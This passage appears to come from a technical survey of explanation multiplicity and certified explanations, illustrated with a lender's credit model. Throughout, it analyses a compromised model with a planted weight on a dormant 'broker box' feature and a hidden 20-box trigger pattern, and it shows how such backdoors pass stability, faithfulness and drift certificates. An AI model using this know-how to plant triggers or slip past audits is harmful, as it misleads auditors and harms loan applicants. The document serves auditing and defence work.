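The experimental results match the predicted direction even for networks retrained from scratch. On the life-expectancy data, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the distance between the two sets of weights from 3.50 to 1.79 and the average difference between gradients from 0.150 to 0.003. With γ at 0.001, replacing the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one lowered the average gradient difference to 0.076.

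Part of the drop to 0.003 may be due to scale. Strong weight decay tends to make gradients smaller, which also makes the differences between them smaller. Multiplying every score by 0.1 would cut the difference by 90 per cent without changing any decision. However, agreement on the top five features doesn't depend on scale, and on the loan data it also improved with more weight decay and smoother activation functions. Lower learning rates, larger batches and shorter training of the base network also made explanations more stable. Because the networks in each comparison had similar accuracy, a lender choosing by accuracy alone would have little reason to pick the settings that gave more stable explanations.

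### Reporting only what good models agree on

The models that predict almost as well as the best one form the Rashomon set. For a class of models 𝓕 and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = { f in 𝓕 : error(f) ≤ lowest error in 𝓕 + ε }.

The Rashomon set is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Laberge and colleagues propose asserting only what all models in the set agree on.

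Suppose the lender adds existing debt as a third feature and accepts any model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. Three models qualify. For one applicant, their Shapley values are:

| Model | Error rate | Income | Credit record | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 7.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 7.9% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In all three models, income and credit record raised the score, and each mattered more than debt. The models differ on whether income mattered more than credit record and whether debt helped or hurt. The lender would report only the shared findings, so the features would be only partly ranked. Averaging the three rows would give 0.57 for income, 0.43 for credit record and −0.12 for debt. Those averages rank income above credit record, which is false for model B, and show debt lowering the score, which is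 false for model C.

Adding models to the set can only remove statements from the consensus. Three training runs therefore tend to make the agreement look greater than it is across the whole set. For linear regression, one can check every member at once. If ŵ is the best set of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the mean squared error of any other weights w exceeds the minimum by (w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ). Any weighted sum a·w therefore ranges, over the whole set, between

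a·ŵ − √( ε·aᵀΣ⁻¹a ) and a·ŵ + √( ε·aᵀΣ⁻¹a ).

Suppose income and credit record each have a standard deviation of 1, their best weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and ε = 0.01. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, income's contribution equals its weight. If the features are uncorrelated, that contribution lies between 0.5 and 0.7 in every good model. If their correlation is 0.99, it lies between −0.11 and 1.31, so income raises the applicant's score in some good models and lowers it in others. But the joint contribution of income and credit record then lies between 1.30 and 1.50. The lender can therefore say with confidence that the two together raised the score, but not how much each contributed.

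The same reasoning applies to the broker box. If nobody in the data ticked it, the models f and f′ have the same error and both belong to the set, along with models that give the box any other weight. For an applicant who ticks the box, a consensus report would omit its effect. An auditor could take this omission as a warning that the data don't limit the box's weight, but couldn't tell from it whether the lender deployed f or f′.

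A consensus report also describes the whole set of models, but the decision to refuse the applicant came from one model. If that was model B, credit record counted for more than income, and the consensus report omits this true and useful fact. In the earlier terms, a consensus report is closer to being true to the data than true to the model.

### Several circuits in one network

Circuit explanations can be ambiguous even for a single model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. The paper tests whether only one explanation meets the usual standards for circuits, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

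The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then accept either. The researchers wanted to know which algorithm the network used and where in the network it was carried out.

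The researchers used two strategies to explain how a network computes XOR. In the first, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was removed, then matched each unit in those circuits to a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value with the one it would have on a different input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their intermediate values to units.

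As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts include many explanations that don't differ substantially. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in a different place as a different explanation. But two distinct algorithms did pass the same strict test in the same network. The inputs, outputs and weights were fixed, so differences in predictions or between models can't explain this result.

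### Two pathways and the test that separates them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example of what is missing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that looked meaningful because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests.

An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is Y = A or B. Either unit alone is enough to make Y equal X. A candidate circuit keeps some of the units and fixes the others at 0. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the candidates give the wrong output at these rates:

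| Units in the circuit | Normal running | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the network runs normally, three of the four circuits reproduce its outputs perfectly, so a faithfulness test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the correct one and leaves a tie between A and B. No preference that treats the two units alike can break this tie, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged.

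Forcing one unit at a time distinguishes the circuits. When A is forced to 1, the network always returns 1, but the circuit with only B still returns X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units passes every test.

Switching a unit off also gives useful evidence, but it is easy to misread. If A is set to 0, the network still returns X, because B is enough to produce it. Someone who switched off each unit in turn and checked only whether the output changed would conclude that neither unit matters. Comparing the network's output with each circuit's output avoids this mistake. With A switched off, the circuit with only A always returns 0, which doesn't match the network when X is 1.

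More tests can only reduce the number of circuits that pass them all. The right tests are obvious in this example, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. The XOR result also shows that forcing internal values can still leave more than one explanation.

### Equal functions with different representations

Researchers often compare networks by their representations, meaning the hidden activations that each input produces. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much these can differ between networks that compute the same function. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which multiply the input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but leaves the output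 the same on every input.

The lender's score, without its constant, can illustrate this. Take two applicants, one with income 2 and credit record 1, the other with income 1 and credit record 2. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.2. Three networks compute the same score:

- The pass-through network copies the two features into its hidden units and gives them output weights of 0.6 and 0.8.
- The recoding network has hidden units (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3, with output weights of 2.0 and 2.2.
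- The single-unit network computes a multiple of the score in one hidden unit and rescales it.

| Network | Similarity of the two applicants' hidden activations | Sensitivity to noise in the inputs | Sensitivity to noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.8 | 1 | 11.0 |
| Recoding | 0 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Single-unit | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two applicants' activations. The applicants activate entirely different units in the recoding network but the same unit to different degrees in the single-unit network, a difference that can't be seen in the networks' outputs.

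The last two columns follow from theorems by Braun and colleagues. For networks that fit the data equally well, the extra error caused by random noise in the inputs is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². This depends only on the function, so it is the same for all three. Random noise in the weights, suitably scaled, causes extra error that grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the data. This sum depends on how the network divides the work between its layers. Its minimum for the two applicants is 5.9, and the single-unit network reaches it if the lender chooses the unit's scale correctly.

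So disturbing the weights can distinguish some networks that no test of their outputs could. It separates the single-unit network from the other two but hardly distinguishes those two from each other. Braun and colleagues prove that, among networks that minimise the sum, the data fully determine the pairwise similarities between hidden activations. Outside that group, almost any pattern of similarities is possible, even among networks that perform well on new data.

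These results also complicate comparisons between networks. In simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether they computed the same function. The result of a comparison also depends on the measure. A linear map converts the pass-through network's activations into the recoding network's and back, so the two would count as identical under a measure based on linear prediction, although their similarities are 0.8 and 0. The single-unit network keeps only the score, so neither set of activations can be recovered from it.

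Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They altered its weights until a plot of the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units that nothing later in the network uses. These additions made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Changing the weights on input directions that never vary in the data made it sensitive to noise in the inputs. The planted weight on the broker box shrinks the radius from randomised smoothing in much the same way.

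Most of these networks were specially constructed, so they show what is possible rather than what training usually produces. When the digit classifier was trained from small starting weights, its representations reflected the digit classes. This is consistent with the findings on weight decay, since keeping weights small narrows the range of solutions that training can reach.

### The level of abstraction

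Whether two networks "work the same way" also depends on how much detail the description includes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) prove that if two language models count as equivalent whenever their descriptions match at some level of detail, then any two models that give the same outputs on a task are equivalent. Each model can be described as a single step from input to output, and these descriptions match whenever the outputs do, so this definition only tests whether the models compute the same function on the task.

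The theorem also covers more detailed descriptions. If each circuit has at least one part that never affects the circuit's output, the two circuits can be translated into each other one-to-one in a way that respects interventions. A useful comparison must therefore fix the level of description and restrict which translations are allowed. A certificate for a circuit would also have to state its level of description, because otherwise a developer could always satisfy it by choosing a coarse enough description.

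Sun and Toneva also offer a test that doesn't require knowing either model's algorithm. They make variants of a model by changing parts that play no role in the task, then check whether the model's hidden activations are closer to those of its variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if closeness doesn't distinguish a model's variants from the other model.

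They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformer networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01 with each other. It would have been almost impossible to tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used, but the hidden activations separated the networks well.

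They then compared separately trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These scores are direct evidence that normally trained models can do the same task in different ways. However, the families also differ in architecture and training data, and the comparison did not hold their predictions equal.

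### What the analyst's choices contribute

To attribute a difference between two circuits to the models, we need to know how much a single model's circuit varies with the method used to find it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for GPT-2 small on the same sentence-completion task. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. A circuit is useful for that purpose only if a second competent analyst would report a compatible one.

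The study varied seven choices, including the search objective, the method for switching off parts of the network, and the measure of circuit performance. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and which layers were mainly responsible.

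Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. Mahale's most lenient criterion required one statement to reach 80 per cent.

Fixing the measure of performance lowered the disagreement most, but only to 59.4 per cent. Changing the random seed, which here selected the example sentences, made almost no difference. So repeating an analysis with new seeds, as researchers often do, would have made the result look far more reliable than it was.

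The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent of their combined connections, partly because their sizes ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 1,000 overlaps with it by only 1 per cent, although the two do not conflict. A fairer comparison uses circuits of equal size and considers only which layers they point to. These layers differed 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for randomly chosen circuits of the same size. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but the choice of method still matters.

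Mahale studied one model and one task, and the figures may differ elsewhere. If they are typical, two teams using different settings would usually report different circuits for identical models. A comparison between models should therefore use the same settings for both and check that any difference persists when the settings change.

Agreement between models also needs a baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. No layer gave significantly better results than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights, though every layer gave better results than guessing. Two trained models could therefore both beat guessing, and so appear to share a way of representing sentiment, when an untrained network would beat guessing too.

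## What existing certificates for explanations prove

Several methods for explanations meet the definition of a certificate used so far, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) cites guarantees from as early as 2019. This contradicts Shakhovska and colleagues' claim that explainable AI "supplies no certificate". Their complaint is more convincing in its narrower form, that hardly anyone bounds faithfulness as a function of operating conditions. None of the methods below covers drift or scarce data, and most certify stability, which is easier to prove than faithfulness.

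### Bounds on the gradient from the weights

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate that bounds how far an attacker can move the input gradient. The auditor chooses a box of inputs around a case, or a box of models in which each weight w may change by up to γ|w|. A program computes a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the gradient. If even the worst gradient within these bounds is close enough to the original, no attacker confined to the box can succeed.

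The program uses interval arithmetic. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit, passes these limits forwards through the network to bound the activations, then passes them backwards to bound the slopes. This requires the weights and takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. The method uses no sampling, so a certificate cannot be wrong by chance, but the range is often wider than necessary. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x₁) and enter the output with opposite signs. They cancel, so the true gradient is always zero. But on a box that crosses x₁ = 0, each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1, and the arithmetic returns a range from −1 to 1.

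The ranges were narrow enough to be useful only when Wicker and colleagues added the width of the ranges to the training loss. This gave certificates against changes of up to 2.5 per cent in every weight on pictures of skin conditions and on chest X-rays, but test accuracy fell by 5 per cent on the skin pictures and 3 per cent on the X-rays. On pictures of blood cells, it fell by 20 per cent. The method has worked on convolutional networks with over half a million weights, but it does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, and the bounds are too loose for a network as large as VGG16.

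Training a network for certified predictions also made its gradients more stable, but they were still about a hundred times less stable than after training for certified gradients. Conversely, when Wicker and colleagues trained networks for stable gradients on handwritten digits, the networks also gained certifiable predictions.

The certificate against changes to the weights does not cover a change to the dormant coordinate's weight. It allows each weight to change by a share of its own size, so a weight of zero cannot change. The reliable model f gives the broker box a weight of zero, so the compromised model f′ lies outside the certified set however large γ is. A fixed allowance of 1.73 for every weight would include f′, but it would also let the weight on income range from −1.13 to 2.33, and the certificate would then prove very little.

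### Voting over altered inputs

Anani and colleagues certify heat maps one pixel at a time. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to an image 100 times, compute a heat map each time, and mark the top K per cent of pixels. The procedure certifies a pixel as important if it would be marked in more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies, and as unimportant if it would be left unmarked in more than 75 per cent. Otherwise it abstains. A normal variable is less than 0.674 standard deviations above its mean 75 per cent of the time, so a certified pixel keeps its status for every image within a distance of 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The confidence level is 99.9 per cent.

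The method works with any explainer and requires computing 100 explanations per image, but the certified radius is small. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker who moves values by one step each can change only 650 of them before leaving the certified ball. The guarantee also applies to the map produced by the vote, which may differ from the explainer's map of the original image.

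The comparison covered 12 explainers and five ImageNet models. In one test, the researchers put four photographs in a square and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter. On the network ResNet-18, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, taken at the last spatial layer, had very high certification rates but did no better than chance at finding the right photograph. Their maps were stable because they were almost constant grid patterns. They still did well on a test of faithfulness, in which deleting the highlighted pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence, probably because the deletion itself left artefacts in the picture.

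*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed voting scheme instead of random noise to certify explanations for graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each explanation is a list of k edges. If an attacker adds or deletes up to M edges, the certificate guarantees with certainty that the predicted label stays the same and at least λ of the k edges stay on the list.

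The scheme assigns every possible edge to one of T groups and builds T smaller graphs, so that changing one edge of the input alters at most one of them. The smaller graphs then vote on the label and on which edges matter. One change to the input can take a vote from an edge in the explanation and give a vote to an edge outside it, so a lead of more than 2M votes survives M changes. For example, a lead of 13 votes survives six changes. The smaller graphs must include some edges that the input does not have. Without these added edges, the smaller graphs were too sparse to explain, and explanation accuracy on one dataset fell from 0.725 to 0.053.

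That dataset contains synthetic graphs whose labels depend on a planted house shape, so the correct explanation is known. The certificate guaranteed that the explanation would contain at least two of the five correct edges despite an average of 6.2 changed edges. Certification requires running the original explainer T times, where T is 70 by default. Without an attack, explanation accuracy was 0.725, compared with 0.740 for the original explainer. On one of the real-world datasets, accuracy dropped much more, from 0.531 to 0.373.

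### Certificates from predictions on chosen inputs

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) certify faithfulness to a model's outputs. They start with an explanation that can make predictions, such as a linear formula, and look for the largest cube around a given input within which those predictions stay close to the model's. The algorithm queries the model at points in a cube. If the predictions are close at every point, it tries a larger cube; otherwise, it tries a smaller one.

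In the lender's case, a straight-line approximation to the predicted probability can serve as the explanation for the applicant at (2, 1). For f, this explanation stays within 0.05 of the model in a cube around the applicant with a half-width of up to 0.74. For f′, with the broker box also allowed to vary, the half-width is 0.33 if the explanation includes the box and only 0.13 if it doesn't, so omitting the box shrinks the certified cube. But a cube needs a half-width of at least 1 to contain a form with the box ticked. If the algorithm queried only forms that an applicant could submit, the explanation without the box would again have a half-width of 0.74.

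A certificate based on sampling can also miss a small region where the explanation fails. If the explanation fails in 1 per cent of the cube, the chance that 1,000 random queries all miss that region is about 0.004 per cent. If it fails in a millionth of the cube, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove bounds that depend on the share of the cube where the explanation fails, which the auditor has to estimate. They also offer an adaptive strategy that concentrates queries near the worst points found so far.

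The search takes little compute. On a synthetic function with 1,000 features, uniform sampling with 10,000 queries per cube found the correct width in 0.6 seconds, while an adapted optimisation toolbox took nearly five minutes. On a home-equity credit dataset, reusing each explanation throughout its region took less than a fifth of the queries LIME would have needed to explain every case separately.

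Other certificates concern explanations that select features. The auditor keeps the selected features, sets the rest to zero, and checks whether restoring some of the zeroed features would change the predicted class. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vision model correctly classified a photograph of a loggerhead turtle using only the patches selected by LIME. Restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

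Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, certify that restoring any r features leaves the class unchanged. They replace the classifier with its average over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. A restored feature matters only in the masks that keep it, so it can move each class probability by at most λ. The lead of the top class over the runner-up therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, which gives

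r = (lead) / 2λ, rounded down.

With λ = 0.25 and a lead of 0.6, the lead divided by 2λ is 1.2, so the certificate covers one restored feature. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the certificate covers no features when λ is above ½. Covering ten features would require a λ of at most 0.05, and the classifier would then receive only about a twentieth of each input, which reduces accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged classifier.

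Jin and colleagues avoid the averaging by settling for a weaker claim. They estimate the stability rate, which is the share of all ways of restoring up to r features that leave the class unchanged. The auditor tries N of them at random and reports the observed share. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 2.996/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 samples are enough, whatever the size of the model or the number of features. An auditor who only wants to know whether changes are rare needs fewer samples. If 22 random trials all leave the class unchanged (ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) = 21.9, rounded up), the auditor can reject a stability rate below 0.9 with the same confidence.

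In their image experiments, each image had 196 patches and the explanation selected 49. There are 529,544 ways to restore up to three of the other 147, so testing 150 samples takes far less computation than testing every combination. But suppose the answer changes if and only if one particular patch is restored. That patch appears in only 2 per cent of the combinations, so the stability rate is 0.98, and the test with 22 trials misses the patch about 64 per cent of the time. The certificate of Xue and colleagues would rule out such a patch, but it often cannot guarantee that the answer stays the same when even one feature is restored.

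The methods of Dhurandhar and of Jin certify a property of an explanation using only the model's predictions, without its weights, gradients or activations. They are not prediction-side certificates in the sense of Theorem 1, because the auditor chooses the inputs, and a photograph with three-quarters of its patches blanked out may well lie outside the support. But they do not fit on the structural side either, where Shakhovska and colleagues place explanation certificates.

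### Designs that tie accuracy to an explanation

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the explanation is part of how the system predicts. The classifier, called Arthur, never sees the whole input. A helper called Merlin picks a few features to show Arthur, trying to get the correct answer, while an adversary called Morgana picks features to try to get a wrong one. Arthur may also answer "don't know".

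The game includes Morgana because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise agree on a code. Merlin could show the income of every applicant who will repay and the credit record of every applicant who will not. Arthur would always be right just by checking which feature he was shown, without using its value. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the income of someone who will default.

Two error rates, both measurable on test data, then set a minimum on how informative the features are. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common and Merlin always argues for repayment with the same feature. Arthur accepts it for 95 per cent of the applicants who repay, and Morgana fools him with it for 2 per cent of those who default. If Morgana finds the feature whenever it is present, at least 0.95/(0.95 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent, of applicants with the feature repay.

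The argument weakens when there are many features. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 applicants who repay, each with one of 50 codes on their form, and 1,000 who default, 20 of whom have all 50 codes. Morgana can fool Arthur about only those 20, or 2 per cent of those who default. But each code appears on the forms of 20 people who repay and 20 who default, so it carries no information about whether someone will repay. The general theorem corrects for this kind of correlation and for a Morgana who is weaker than Merlin. Both corrections are hard to determine on large problems, and the published experiments use two small datasets. The guarantee also covers only how much the features reveal about the label, not how Arthur uses them.

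*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers return the largest number in a list. Running a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof checks how well the weights fit this explanation and lowers the bound to allow for every deviation, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound but doesn't make it false.

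The form with 20 boxes shows why understanding a network shortens a proof about it. One could find the most that the boxes can add to a score by trying all 1,048,576 settings. But the boxes affect the score only through the planted hidden unit, W·max(0, m − 19½), where m is the number of boxes that match. Someone who knows this can calculate the limit directly, since m is at most 20 and the unit therefore adds at most W/2. An account that left out the unit would not yield a valid limit, because the proof has to cover everything in the network.

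Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small deviations with no apparent structure accumulated, and this is likely to be worse in larger networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine permutations. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful bound. With a more complete one, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input.

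A good compact proof is evidence that an account captures enough of the mechanism to explain the model's accuracy. It does not prove that the account is the only one, and it covers only the inputs in the accuracy claim. If the broker box is empty for all of those inputs, the proof for f′ can omit the planted weight. The same is true of a Merlin-Arthur guarantee measured on the lender's data.

### The certificates applied to the dormant coordinate

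Both models in the lender's example have linear scores, so their gradients are constant and their weights are exact explanations. The table applies the certificates to the score's gradient, using a planted weight of 1.73. The feature selection is for the applicant at (2, 1) with an empty box.

| Check | Reliable model f | Compromised model f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the gradient over any box of inputs | Only (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Only (0.6, 0.8, 1.73) |
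| Top-ranked feature under added noise | Always credit record | Always broker box |
| Fidelity of the weights as a formula for the score | Exact everywhere | Exact everywhere |
| Stability rate of selecting income and credit record | 100% | 100% |
| F with f as the reference | 1 | 0.5 |
| F with f′ as the reference | 0.5 | 1 |

The compromised model, f′, passes every test of stability and faithfulness, as it should, because its explanation correctly reports a large weight on the broker box. Anyone who read that explanation would see the problem. The model fails only when it is compared with f, and the last row shows that f also fails when f′ is the reference. The auditor therefore has to know beforehand which model to trust.

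Shakhovska and colleagues use this comparison to help define a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions under which coverage and F both stay above their limits. They state that, given valid coverage and continuity, every model has such a region around normal conditions. If the reference is the model's own profile under normal conditions, F starts at 1 for both f and the compromised model f′, so f′ gets an envelope too.

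### Where a trusted reference comes from

An earlier version of the model is the most convenient reference, but any fault already in it becomes part of the standard. An auditor could instead train a new model on vetted data, but Meyer and colleagues found that ordinary retraining also changes explanations a good deal. The limit on F has to allow for that variation, so a compromise that changes explanations no more than retraining does can go undetected.

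A single distance also cannot distinguish a legitimate update from a compromise. Suppose the lender adds existing debt to its score with a weight of −0.8, because past loans show that debt predicts default. The cosine distance from the old profile is 1 − 1/√1.64 = 0.22, which exceeds the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues use, so the legitimate update fails. A planted weight of 0.7 on the broker box gives a distance of 0.18 and passes.

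The lender could do better by stating in advance which features an update should affect and then checking each entry in the profile against that statement. This would distinguish an expected change in debt from an unexpected change in the broker box. The lender could also ask what evidence supports each weight. Past loans can confirm or refute the weight on debt, but no past applicant ticked the broker box, so no data could have justified giving it any weight.

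This suggests that an auditor could, without a reference model, reject any substantial weight on a feature that never varied in the training data. Weight decay shrinks such a weight towards zero during training, so a large one means either that someone put it there or that the auditor has not seen all the data. This rule is easy to apply to a linear model, but it would miss the 20-box pattern, in which every box varies and only one combination is absent. A written policy could also serve as a reference. If the lender has decided that brokers must not affect its decisions, an auditor can check whether the model complies by ticking the broker box on test applications, without comparing explanations.

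### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also deals with accuracy and explanation separately. It treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and the instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain that output. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

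The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, so the delay may affect it in practice as well.

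None of the three articles sets a threshold for how faithful or stable an explanation must be, or names a way to measure these qualities. The Act does require the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on explainability, describes aims and methods but sets no minimum score, and nor do the four NIST principles. A lender can therefore state that its model is right 92.8 per cent of the time, but it has no agreed figure to report for its explanations.
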